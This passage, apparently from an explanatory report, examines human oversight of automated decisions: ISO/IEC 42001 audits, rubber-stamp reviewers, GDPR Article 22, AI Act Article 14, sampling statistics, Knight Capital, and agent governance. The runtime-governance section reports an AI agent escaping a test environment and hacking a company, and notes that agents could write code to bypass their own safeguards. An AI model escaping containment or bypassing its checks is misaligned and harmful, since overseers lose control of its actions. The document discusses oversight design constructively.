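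| Annex A, the controls | No mention | Yes, if it gives reasons in the Statement of Applicability |
| Annex B, the guidance | Reviewers, override powers, oversight roles | Yes, without giving reasons there |

Under clause 6.1.3, the organisation has to consider the guidance in Annex B but doesn't have to follow it. NIST, the US standards institute, reads the standard in much the same way. When it compared ISO/IEC 42001 with its own AI risk framework, it matched the framework's item on oversight roles mainly to Annex B. Some commercial guides are less accurate. One by the compliance company Hicomply (2025) describes eleven control areas, including "accountability and human oversight", but Annex A has nine, and human oversight is not among them.

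On paper, then, a company could be certified with no human reviewer if its risk assessment supports that choice. Some auditors would object. One, writing for Teleport, describes an organisation whose AI tool sent users a daily status report. When the auditor looked, that day's report made no sense, and nobody had noticed because nobody had the job of checking it. In a certification audit, the auditor would expect this to count as a "major nonconformance", the more serious grade of failure.

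That seems a reasonable reaction to a report full of nonsense, but the organisation could reply that no control requires a person to read the output and that an automatic check would be enough. Different auditors may therefore have held two certified companies to different expectations about human review.

### What auditors ask to see

An auditor examining a review step will usually want the written procedure, the names of the people responsible and proof that they did the work. Teleport's list of suitable evidence includes:

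- a record of who checked an output and when;
- an approval dated before the output went out;
- a ticket showing that someone escalated a case to a human;
- a log showing that a person paused, stopped, rejected or overrode the system.

For riskier uses, the auditor also looks for the permission that gave the reviewer authority to intervene, and for a record of what happened afterwards. Beyond checking the paperwork, the auditor asks when the reviewer last flagged a problem. If the answer is never, the auditor concludes that the review is "simply a sign-off" rather than oversight.

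This is a good question, and a few of the organisations described earlier would have struggled to answer it. But one recorded override proves only that a reviewer could disagree and once did. It doesn't show whether the reviewer was right, how many errors got through that week or whether anyone opened the files. Planted-error tests would help to show how many errors get through. The standard doesn't require them, although its guidance on measuring a system's performance mentions deliberately introducing erroneous data.

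Sampling works well for finding missing records. If 5% of a company's refusals went out without an approval, an auditor who picked 25 refusals at random would have a 72% chance of finding at least one of them. But if every refusal has an approval and most of the approvals are meaningless, the auditor could check the name and time on a thousand records and find nothing wrong.

### An approval every 12 seconds

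A hypothetical credit card company uses software that refuses 6,300 applications a day. Its written procedure says "a reviewer approves each refusal". Three reviewers do this, and the logs show that each approves one every 12 seconds, seven hours a day. If a proper check takes six minutes, the company needs 90 reviewers.

The procedure passes the first stage of the audit because it names a role and a task. In the second stage, the auditor picks 25 refusals from the past three months, and every one has a reviewer's name, a date and a time. Because the 25 come from different days, the time stamps don't show how fast the reviewers work. To find that out, the auditor would have to ask for one reviewer's log for a whole day, or divide 6,300 refusals by three people.

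An auditor who does notice the problem still needs grounds for recording a nonconformity, which the standard defines as the "non-fulfilment of a requirement". The auditor can hold the company to requirements it has written for itself, so the outcome depends heavily on the wording of its procedure.

If the procedure requires the reviewer to open the file and check the applicant's income, and the logs show that nobody opened the files, the auditor should record a nonconformity because the company broke its own rule. The same applies if some refusals went out without approval. But this company's procedure states only that a reviewer "approves" each refusal. A click counts as approval, so the company has followed its procedure. The standard sets no minimum review time, so a 12-second review does not breach it.

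The auditor could still rely on clause 8.1, which requires a company to monitor whether its controls are effective and to consider corrective action if they don't achieve the intended results. If the company's risk plan lists the approval step as a protection against wrongful refusals, the auditor can ask how many it has prevented. A company that has never checked hasn't monitored the control, which is a nonconformity regardless of what is in its written procedure.

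The company may answer with a quarterly report that gives an override rate of 0.2% and describes the control as effective. An auditor would find this harder to challenge, because the standard defines effectiveness by how far the company achieves its own planned results, and it may never have planned to catch a particular share of errors. The auditor might then record the pace of review as an "opportunity for improvement", a milder finding that doesn't prevent certification.

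### How to pass by promising less

If the auditor records a nonconformity, the company has to correct it, look for the cause and check that the correction worked. It could hire another 87 reviewers, but changing the procedure would be much cheaper.

An honest new version might read: "The software issues refusals. An analyst reviews 50 of them each week, and any that an applicant disputes." At six minutes each, the 50 files take five hours a week, so the company can easily keep this promise. Applicants may even be slightly better off, because someone would now read 50 files properly. But the company would hold the same certificate as a competitor with 90 reviewers.

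The standard does require the company to plan the change and, if it is significant, to repeat the risk assessment. The guidance also lists a change in the level of automation as a possible reason to redo the impact assessment. Someone in management has to accept the remaining risk, and that decision leaves a record.

The company may also be unable to drop the review on its own. Control A.9.4 requires it to use the system in line with the accompanying documentation. If the software vendor's instructions call for a person to check every refusal, the company can't remove that requirement by rewriting an internal procedure.

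The law may be a bigger obstacle. The standard requires an AI policy that commits the company to meeting applicable requirements, which in the EU include Article 22 of the GDPR. A company that documents that its software refuses people on its own has admitted to making solely automated decisions, so it needs one of the article's exceptions. It probably needed one before, since a 12-second approval is unlikely to count as meaningful human involvement, but the old procedure made this less obvious.

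The company therefore has a reason to prefer a vaguer sentence, such as "a reviewer confirms each refusal in the system". The three reviewers can satisfy it by clicking once every 12 seconds. The company keeps the appearance of human involvement, and the auditor can object only by arguing that the review is ineffective.

A customer who cares about the difference should ask for the certificate's scope, the Statement of Applicability and the review procedure. The customer should also ask how many decisions each reviewer handles in a day, because the answer may be more informative than the documents combined.

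### What the paperwork is good for

The case for management standards is that many organisations have weak review because nobody is in charge of it. At the tenant-screening firm, for example, no one had the job of noticing how little time reviewers had left for each file.

ISO/IEC 42001 makes that kind of neglect harder. Top management must assign responsibility for the AI management system and for reporting on its performance. The organisation must audit itself at planned intervals, and top management must review trends in the problems found. When something goes wrong, the organisation must find out why, check whether the same thing is happening elsewhere and record its response.

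The control on reporting concerns could help reviewers. It calls for a process for raising concerns about the organisation's role in relation to an AI system, and the guidance recommends anonymity or confidentiality, a route to management and protection from reprisals. A reviewer who can't do the job in 12 seconds could use this process to report the problem. If managers ignored the report, a court or regulator could later find out when they knew about the problem.

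If an organisation documents its resources and finds that it has too few people, Annex B advises it to revise the system's design or the requirements for deploying it. This is more direct than anything in the Dutch authority's draft questions, but it is guidance, so the organisation can consider it and continue without making changes.

All of this depends on somebody recording a problem, and the organisation decides what to monitor. If the card company tracks only whether each refusal has an approval, its reports will show 100% compliance every quarter, and top management will see no worrying trend. The standard can make an organisation act on a bad result, but it doesn't make it run the test that would produce one, so it is most useful to organisations that want to know how well their reviewers perform.

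### Who chooses and checks the auditor

A company that wants a certificate chooses its own certification body and pays for the audit. An auditor who asks for a reviewer's full daily log may find more problems, but risks losing the client to a competitor who accepts 25 signatures. The client also has little reason to choose a tougher audit if its customers only ask whether it has the certificate.

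Accreditation is the main safeguard. An accreditation body examines a certification body's methods and the competence of its staff, and watches it carry out an audit. According to Sigman, who also works for Schellman, it repeats the process every year. Unaccredited bodies also issue certificates. Sigman mentions an organisation that claimed to be the first certified under ISO/IEC 42001 before the final draft was officially published. A customer should therefore check who issued the certificate as well as what it covers.

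In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the bodies that audit AI management systems (ISO, 2025). It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, and covers conflicts of interest, the technical knowledge auditors need and the use of outside experts. It also has a binding annex on audit time. Without one, a certification body could win clients by offering a shorter, cheaper audit.

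BSI, the UK's national standards body, presented the new standard, ISO/IEC 42006, as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI also certifies companies under ISO/IEC 42001, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting these certificates. Its product page, *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), describes ISO/IEC 42001 certification as "a new certification market" and cites this as the reason for specific rules on auditors' competence.

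Better rules should produce more competent and more independent auditors. We could test this by sending two certification bodies to the same company and seeing whether both notice the 12-second approvals. But even an excellent auditor has to judge the card company against the standard and the company's own procedures, so the company can pass an honest audit if those require little.

### Why the certificate carries no weight under the AI Act

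If a provider follows a harmonised standard, the AI Act presumes that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, and anyone who disagrees has to show otherwise. This is called the "presumption of conformity". According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, a European standard confers this presumption only once it has been published in the EU's Official Journal.

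ISO/IEC 42001 does not confer this presumption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the standard's goals and definitions are not aligned with the quality management system the Act requires. For example, the card company decides which risks are acceptable under the standard, but that decision doesn't settle whether its oversight is adequate under the Act.

ISO/IEC 42001 is now a European standard, but adoption alone doesn't create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, and buyers could easily think it does. iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) lists the Slovenian edition, published in May. The "EN" shows that the European standards bodies have adopted the text.

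EN 18286, on quality management, is the standard written for that purpose. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies that produced it, call it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert reports that it became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't have to start again, since BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) says it can use a mapping between its existing system and the Act's obligations.

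EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. A provider that follows the standard has to show separately that people can oversee its product as Article 14 requires.

### The draft standard on human oversight

The European standards bodies originally planned to cover human oversight in prEN 18229-1 ("pr" marks a draft), and AESIA was still expecting that standard in December 2025. By May 2026, the title of the part 1 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), mentioned only logging, and human oversight had moved to a separate draft, prEN 18229-3.

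The German standards body published that draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Its contents list, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), shows that the drafters considered systems too fast for a person to follow. It has separate clauses on the time available to react, "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" and overload.

The draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has no category for approving every decision before it takes effect. Only the clauses on remote biometric identification plainly provide for such approval. They include technical measures to prevent the use of unreviewed matches, which fits the two-person check in Article 14(5). If the final text keeps this structure, a provider could probably conform without designing its system for case-by-case review.

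The draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias, so a warning in the manual may not be enough. Another clause covers limits on the risk that remains when a provider leaves oversight measures to the deployer. But the headings don't show how strict the clauses are, and the wording may change in response to comments. The national standards bodies still have to approve a final text, and the Commission has to publish its reference before the standard can support a presumption of conformity with Article 14.

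A separate international draft, DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025), offers guidance on human oversight and was open for comment until February 2026. Because it is guidance, an organisation could learn from it without having to meet a fixed level of performance.

Even a strict European standard would address only part of the problem. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, prEN 18229-3 is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The card company's software supplier could follow it in full, providing a clear screen, a working override and a test for automation bias. But the card company would still decide how many reviewers to employ, and it could give those tools to three people with 6,300 refusals to review each day.

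## Replacing case-by-case review with sampling, limits and stop controls

The lender from earlier makes 40,000 credit decisions a day, and its 20 reviewers can properly check 1,400 of them. If the lender stops claiming that its reviewers read everything, it has to choose which 1,400 they read and how to protect the other 38,600 applicants. It can check a random sample, send selected cases to a person, set limits that the software can't exceed, give someone the power to stop the system, or combine these.

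### Checking a random sample

The software randomly selects 1,400 of the day's decisions for reviewers to check, and the lender uses the results to estimate how often the system goes wrong. The selection has to be random because reviewers who could skip tedious files might also skip the ones with the most mistakes.

Suppose they find no serious error, such as a refusal based on another person's debts. There may still be some among the decisions they didn't read. If the system makes serious errors at a rate p, the chance of finding none in 1,400 random files is (1 − p)^1,400. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

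**(1 − p)^1,400 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / 1,400 ≈ 0.21%**

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. At an error rate of 0.21%, the lender would make about 86 serious errors in its 40,000 daily decisions. The true number may be much lower, but one sample with no serious errors can't rule out 86.

Clean samples on 20 consecutive working days would lower the bound to about four serious errors a day, provided nothing changed over that period. If the lender updated the software on day 11, half of the samples would come from a version it no longer uses.

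The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error they see. If they catch half, the one-day bound doubles to about 171 errors, and if they catch a fifth, it rises to about 429. A lender that relies on sampling therefore needs planted-error tests as much as a lender that claims to review every case.

A large sample can still include too few people from a small group to reveal errors that affect them. If one applicant in 100 has recently arrived from abroad, the sample will contain about 14 such applicants. Even if the reviewers find nothing wrong in those 14 files, the system could be making serious errors in up to 19% of such cases, or 77 of the 400 it handles each day. The lender can draw extra files from that group, but only if it suspects a problem there.

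Sampling works best against large, sudden failures. If a bug corrupted 1% of decisions, reviewers would see about 14 bad files on the first day. If it affected only ten applicants a day, at least one of them would appear in the sample on only about 30% of days, so the bug would probably harm a few dozen people before anyone saw an example.

The lender also needs a rule for acting on the results, because sampling alone only produces a report. At the lender's usual error rate of 2%, a day's sample contains about 28 errors of all kinds. More than 40 would be unlikely to occur by chance, so the lender could decide beforehand to pause all refusals if reviewers find that many.

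### Sending selected cases to a person

The lender can also give reviewers the cases most likely to be wrong, or those in which a mistake would do the most harm. The software ranks decisions by its confidence score, the size of the loan or the outcome, and sends reviewers as many cases from the top of the list as 20 people can handle.

Reviewing the decisions the software is least certain about can prevent far more errors than reviewing a random sample. A random sample of 1,400 files contains about 28 of the day's 800 errors, so reviewers who catch 60% of them prevent about 17. If the 1,400 least certain decisions contain 400 errors, the same catch rate prevents 240. Reviewers may catch fewer than that, since cases that are hard for the software are often hard for people too.

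If people review only the cases where the system has low confidence, they miss its high-confidence mistakes. For example, if the software merges the records of two applicants with the same name, the combined file may look unusually complete, and the system may give its answer a high confidence score. In that case, no one reviews it. One respondent, Shankar S, raised this problem when the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of financial regulators, consulted in 2026 on how banks should use AI. Some of the FSB's examples called in a person when the AI had low confidence, so the oversight depended on the system it was meant to oversee.

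The lender can compensate by sampling the cases it didn't refer, but then it has to refer fewer. If it keeps 1,200 reviews for uncertain cases and uses 200 for a random sample of the rest, finding no errors in the sample shows only that the error rate among the rest is probably below 1.5%, which still allows up to 582 errors a day.

Referral by outcome sends files to a person based on the software's decision, not its confidence. If the lender refuses 30% of applicants and has a person read every refusal before it goes out, it needs about 171 reviewers to read 12,000 files a day. That is a lot more than 20, but far fewer than the 571 needed to read everything, and the reviewers spend their time on the applicants with the most reason to want a review. The lender would still miss applicants whom the software wrongly approved for loans they can't afford.

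### Limits set in advance

A person can decide beforehand what the software may never do. The lender might forbid loans above five times the applicant's income, or hold all refusals once the refusal rate in any hour exceeds 45%. The software checks each decision against these limits almost instantly and blocks any that break them.

When people cannot review each decision, they can often review the rules behind the decisions instead. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a large bank, one of the FSB's case studies, that monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. An AI agent proposes new detection rules, and the bank's fraud team approves each one before it goes live. The system has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20% in a year. Without a comparison,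 nobody can tell how much of that fall came from the agent or whether the human approvals contributed.

A limit catches only problems that someone foresaw and found a way to measure. It works well against excess, such as an oversized loan or a surge in refusals. It does little to help a nurse with a steady income whose loan application the software refuses by mistake, because that refusal looks like any other and breaks no limit.

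### A stop control

With a stop control, someone who sees an alert can halt all or part of the system until the lender understands what went wrong. This shortens a failure but doesn't prevent one. If applications arrive evenly around the clock, the lender makes about 28 decisions a minute, so a fault that someone notices after an hour has affected about 1,670 people. Stopping the software doesn't recall the letters it has sent, and the lender needs good logs to find out who received them.

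The person who can stop the system also has reasons to hesitate. Every applicant has to wait while it is off, and an employee who stops it on the busiest day of the year because of a false alarm will have to justify the decision. Written thresholds help because the employee can point to a rule rather than defend a hunch.

### How the measures fare under the two laws

Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight commensurate with the risk, so a good combination of sampling, limits and stop controls might satisfy it, though no authority or court has yet said so. These measures are much less likely to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, because it concerns the decision made about each person.

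| Measure | Article 14 of the AI Act | Article 22 of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Helps people monitor the system and detect anomalies. Weak by itself if a single error can do grave harm | Takes a sampled decision outside the article only if the reviewer can change it before it takes effect. Unsampled decisions stay solely automated |
| Selective referral | Could be commensurate if the lender can show that the risky cases reach a person | Takes referred decisions outside the article if the review is meaningful. The rest stay solely automated |
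| Advance limits | The provider can build them in, but overseers must still be able to understand and override the system | Do not count. Nobody takes part in the individual decision |
| Stop control | Article 14(4) lists it, along with other abilities that overseers need | Does not count, for the same reason |

If the lender samples before decisions take effect, a person decides the applications of 1,400 randomly selected applicants a day, and a machine decides the other 38,600. For those 38,600, the lender needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 and, in most cases, must offer human review on request.

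The contract exception may be harder to use than the lender hopes. An applicant's lawyer could argue that automation isn't necessary because 171 people could read every refusal, and the lender couldn't rebut that by citing cost alone.

### Algorithmic trading, where nobody reads the orders

Trading firms have operated for years without a person reviewing each order. Their software sends orders to stock exchanges faster than anyone could read them. Regulators allow this but set rules for nearly everything else about the process.

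The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. The rule requires brokers with access to a market to establish, document and maintain controls on the risks of that access. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the controls must deal with erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders that exceed the broker's preset credit and capital thresholds. The chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply.

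The EU's rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires a firm to test an algorithm away from live trading and to have someone designated by senior management authorise its use. The firm must also set limits on the price, value and number of orders before using the algorithm. Once a year, it must check that its systems can cope with twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

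A firm must also have a "kill functionality" that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. To use it, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, adds that the firm must be able to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, with a single decision.

The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU. Its financial conduct regulator's version, the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems*, shows where people come in:

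- The trader in charge of an algorithm monitors it in real time, and so does a risk control function that doesn't report to that trader.
- After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.
- If the firm wants to send an order that its limits have blocked, the risk management function must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. This is allowed only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade.

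Under these rules, a blocked order stays blocked if nobody has time to look at it, whereas the lender's refusals go out anyway. The lender could copy the trading rule by holding unusual refusals until a person releases them, though applicants would then wait longer.

The trading rules also require a firm to employ "a sufficient number of staff" with the necessary skills. That is vague, but Article 26 of the AI Act doesn't mention staff numbers.

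#### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost control of its trading software. The SEC (2013) traced the failure to 2005, when Knight moved part of the program that routed its orders to the market. The move broke a function that Knight no longer meant to use but had left in place. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code incorrectly, and certain orders triggered the broken function. The router no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more.

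In the first 45 minutes after the market opened, Knight's router sent more than 4 million orders, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. A person reading one order a second without a break would have needed 46 days to read them all. Knight traded more than 397 million shares, took on several billion dollars in unwanted positions, and eventually lost more than $460 million.

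Knight's staff had a chance to prevent the failure. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and identified an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, so employees may have been used to ignoring them.

Knight already had limits, but its financial risk controls could not block orders that exceeded the firm's overall capital threshold. It also hadn't linked the account that received the trades to the automated controls on its total exposure. It had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders coming in, which might have caught the fault within seconds, and it lacked adequate written procedures for employees to follow in a serious incident.

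Knight had also assessed its controls, but according to the SEC, it focused largely on listing them and ensuring that they worked as intended, rather than on what might happen if the router malfunctioned. An auditor could make the same mistake with an AI system by only confirming that it has a stop button and a set of limits. A limit, like a human reviewer, can exist in name only, and an auditor can find out by sending it something it should block.

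Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the failure had cost the firm.

#### Who bears the loss

The trading loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) reported that Knight's shares lost three quarters of their value in two days and that it later merged with Getco, a rival that had helped rescue it. Any trading firm that followed the story had a strong reason to test its own limits, regardless of what the SEC required.

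When a lender wrongly refuses a good borrower, it loses a little interest and probably never finds out, but the applicant may lose a home. A lender free to choose its own limits will choose ones that protect it from bad loans, such as a cap on loan size. It has much less reason to adopt a limit that protects applicants from mistaken refusals, so a regulator that borrows from the trading rules would have to require that limit specifically.

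Runaway trading can also hurt people outside the firm. The market access rule's aims, quoted by the law firm Seward & Kissel, include protecting other market participants and the stability of the financial system. The campaign group Better Markets warned the FSB that firms may have little private incentive to manage AI risks whose harm falls largely on others. But a trading firm shares in the damage and sees its own losses quickly, while wrongful refusals don't show up in anybody's accounts.

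Stopping is also easier for a trading firm than for a benefits office. The firm can cancel its open orders and stop trading for the afternoon. If a benefits office switches off its software, families wait for money they need, unless enough staff remain to decide the cases by hand.

### Deciding in advance what an AI agent must ask about

AI agents have revived interest in setting rules beforehand. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a philosophical paper by Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), starts from a dilemma. If people approve each action, they defeat the purpose of an agent, as Gardhouse and colleagues also argued, but if they look only at overall patterns, they may notice harm too late.

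The paper proposes "anticipatory" oversight, which has three phases. First, the person responsible writes a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must call a human. The agent then works within that agenda. Afterwards, the person inspects the logs and the agent's stated justifications, and revises the agenda for the next round.

The paper's example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. It sorts dozens of messages an hour, drafts routine replies and declines unimportant requests. The leader can't read every reply without doing the agent's job herself, but she could specify that unpublished results are confidential and that any message from a journalist comes to her first.

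A manager gives a human secretary similar instructions, but the secretary also learns the unwritten ones from training and years in the office, and can explain in conversation how she understands them. Baum and colleagues argue that nobody can rely on this with an AI agent, so the person in charge has to make the underlying plans and values explicit. This is hard because few people could write down everything they'd want a good secretary to know, and they may discover what they left out only after the agent has sent something embarrassing.

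The paper sorts such failures by whether they arise in the specification, its translation for the machine, the agent's compliance or the later inspection. It argues that the person who set the agenda is morally accountable for the outcome, even when not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. This is fairer than blaming whoever was watching the screen, as long as the person who sets the agenda can actually change it.

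Baum and colleagues say their approach is arguably in line with Article 14, and the wording seems to allow it. But somebody has to read the logs in the inspection phase, and an organisation with thousands of agents would have too many to read in full, so it would have to sample them. The approach also does not help satisfy Article 22, because a manager who writes rules in advance takes no part in the rejections that follow.

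*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) offers a more technical way to decide when an agent must ask. It argues that many violations consist of a sequence of actions, each harmless alone. For example, an agent might be allowed to read a confidential database and to email someone outside the company, but doing both could leak the data. Ordinary access controls can ban either action, but they usually can't take into account what the agent did before.

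So the proposal evaluates each step in light of the whole path that led to it:

**violation probability = policy(agent, steps so far, proposed next step, state of the organisation)**

Suppose a bank estimates a 0.1% chance of a violation for an ordinary external email, and a 15% chance if the agent has already read confidential deal data. If the bank requires human approval above 5%, only the second email waits for review. The check has to run outside the agent, because an agent that can write code could write code that bypasses its own safeguards. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) mentions that an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

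Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval as one step that such a policy can require, and one that will sometimes fail. An agent may have broken a rule before anyone sees the request, and an attacker could lead the agent to the approval step through a series of innocent-looking actions. A rule that requires approval for payments above €10,000 has the same problem, because it misses two payments of €6,000 unless the policy adds them up.

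The threshold also determines how many reviewers the bank needs. If its agents take 100,000 actions a day and 1% need approval, reviewing each for three minutes takes 50 hours a day, or about seven people. If 5% need approval, the bank needs 36. A manager with seven reviewers will be tempted to raise the threshold until the team can handle the queue, whatever the risk. The paper has no experimental results and lists risk calibration as an open problem, so the bank would have little guidance on whether 15% was the right figure.

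Some limits could be imposed from outside the organisation. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (Denton, 2025), a post on a Bank of England staff blog, suggested using payment systems as chokepoints for monitoring and controlling agents. A payment system can block an agent's purchases and restore access later. This would not restrain an agent that causes damage without spending money.

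### Financial officials on the human in the loop

Some financial regulators now publicly doubt that humans can approve every action an AI agent takes. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told the European Central Bank's Sintra forum on 30 June that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic" (*Agents of change*, 2026). She added that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that finance may need more sophisticated governance and accountability.

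Breeden's main examples were agents that trade or make payments. If many trading agents react to the same event in the same way, they could make a market panic worse even if each firm's own controls work. She therefore raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market. For payments, she thought the hardest questions were how customers authorise an agent to make many purchases and who is liable when a purchase is wrong or fraudulent.

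A month earlier, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB considered it more important to retain overall accountability. Banks and insurers had told the Bank much the same at meetings in late 2025. According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants said that agents posed a challenge to the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. These firms have a financial interest in this view because they would save money with fewer reviewers, but the arithmetic supports it.

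Accountability is a weaker protection than it may sound, because it works through fear of consequences, and a senior manager faces none unless somebody discovers the error. Still, having to answer for a system gives the manager a reason to supervise it well, which is better than leaving the blame with a hurried reviewer.

The FSB's draft guidance of June 2026 tried to turn this position into practice. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an FSB presentation of the draft, asks firms to match human oversight to a system's materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. According to The Asian Banker, the draft described six models of oversight and favoured "human-in-command" for agents. Under that model, people would set the limits of an agent's autonomy without approving its individual decisions, and other AI systems would do some of the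 monitoring. The draft kept a human check for riskier actions. The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) gives the example of financial transactions above certain thresholds.

After the consultation, the FSB moved partway back towards human involvement. Reuters reports that the final guidance, published on 15 October, calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", saying that they don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Baum and colleagues give a similar reason for spelling out an agent's instructions.

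The guidance is not binding, and the FSB has no power to change data protection law. A European bank could follow it closely, set sensible triggers and let an agent make all small-loan refusals without human review. The bank would still need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR for any refusal with a significant effect.

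## Using AI systems to review AI decisions

The lender's 20 reviewers could rely on a second AI system instead of reading a random sample of decisions. The first system decides each application, and the second checks every decision against the documents and the lending rules. The reviewers see only the decisions that the second system flags, or a summary of what it found.

Suppose the checker flags 90% of the wrong decisions and 1% of the correct ones. The lender makes 40,000 decisions a day and 800 are wrong, so its reviewers get 1,112 flags. At six minutes each, 16 people can review them, compared with the 571 needed to review every decision. About two thirds of the flagged decisions are wrong, which should also help reviewers catch the errors, since they tend to miss rare ones.

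### Software cannot be the required human

An AI checker can't serve as the human reviewer the law requires, however accurate it is. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that "natural persons" can oversee a high-risk system, and Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to "human intervention". In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight as active involvement by at least one human operator. AESIA, Spain's AI agency, also wants a human present at some point in the process.

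Adding a second AI system to check the first changes little under Article 22. If nobody reads the 38,888 decisions the checker clears, they are still solely automated, and the lender still needs an exception. The UK test, as the ICO describes it, leads to the same result, because no human is involved when two systems agree. The 1,112 flagged decisions can fall outside Article 22 if a reviewer properly considers each one before it takes effect, but they may not if the reviewer does whatever the flag suggests. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS recommends presuming that the process is automated, though it offers this as practical advice, not legal interpretation.

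Article 14 leaves more room for AI review. The European Commission's consolidated text mentions "human-machine interface tools", and an AI checker that points a person to the most doubtful decisions could be one. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) supports a flexible reading, arguing that well-designed oversight under Article 14 may protect people better than putting a human step in each decision, as Article 22 seems to require.

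A contributor to *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 discussion on a European Commission forum, doubted that many organisations would have employees supervise every AI-assisted decision. He expected AI agents to monitor whether human oversight remained available and effective. This is one user's opinion, and no authority has yet had to decide whether it is right.

However, the person now depends on a second system they can't check either. If the checker clears a wrongful refusal, nobody is likely to open the file. The EDPS warns against assuming that automated systems will hand unusual cases to a human, because a system can be highly uncertain and still carry on if it has no built-in way to defer. A reassuring daily summary may also lead the person to trust the checker too much, which is the kind of automation bias that overseers are meant to watch for under Article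 14.

This objection is right about individual cases, but a person can measure a checker's accuracy without understanding how it works. The lender can plant errors in thousands of test files and run them through the checker overnight, which it could never do with human reviewers. It can also have people read a random sample of the decisions the checker cleared. Without such measurements, the overseer is taking the checker on trust, and it is hard to see how that makes oversight of the system it checks effective.

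Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act makes providers specify oversight measures but doesn't clearly require deployers to carry them out, since the general duty to follow instructions may not cover complex oversight mechanisms. If they are right, a software company could supply a good checker and the lender using the software could switch it off to save money.

### Two checks are rarely independent

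If the first system is wrong in 2% of cases and the checker misses 10% of those errors, the share that gets past both is:

**0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2%**

That leaves 80 errors a day instead of 800. But the calculation assumes that the checker is no more likely to miss errors in hard cases than in easy ones. If the first system merges the records of two applicants with the same name, and the checker reads the merged record, both systems will classify the refusal as correct.

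Let s be the share of the first system's errors that fall in a blind spot of this kind, where the checker misses everything. It still misses 10% of the rest:

**Errors that survive = N × e × (s + (1 − s) × 0.10)**

N is again the number of decisions and e the error rate.

| Share of errors in a shared blind spot | Errors the checker misses each day | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 0.2% |
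| 25% | 260 | 0.65% |
| 50% | 440 | 1.1% |
| 75% | 620 | 1.55% |

Reviewers will also dismiss some correct flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food aid, assumes that the AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that human review corrects 80% of the real errors it examines. Together they fix 64% of detectable errors. The rates are assumed, but in any such arrangement the share of errors fixed is the product of the two rates. If the lender's reviewers corrected 80% of the real errors flagged to them, 224 errors a day would remain even with no shared blind spot.

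### How often models make the same mistakes

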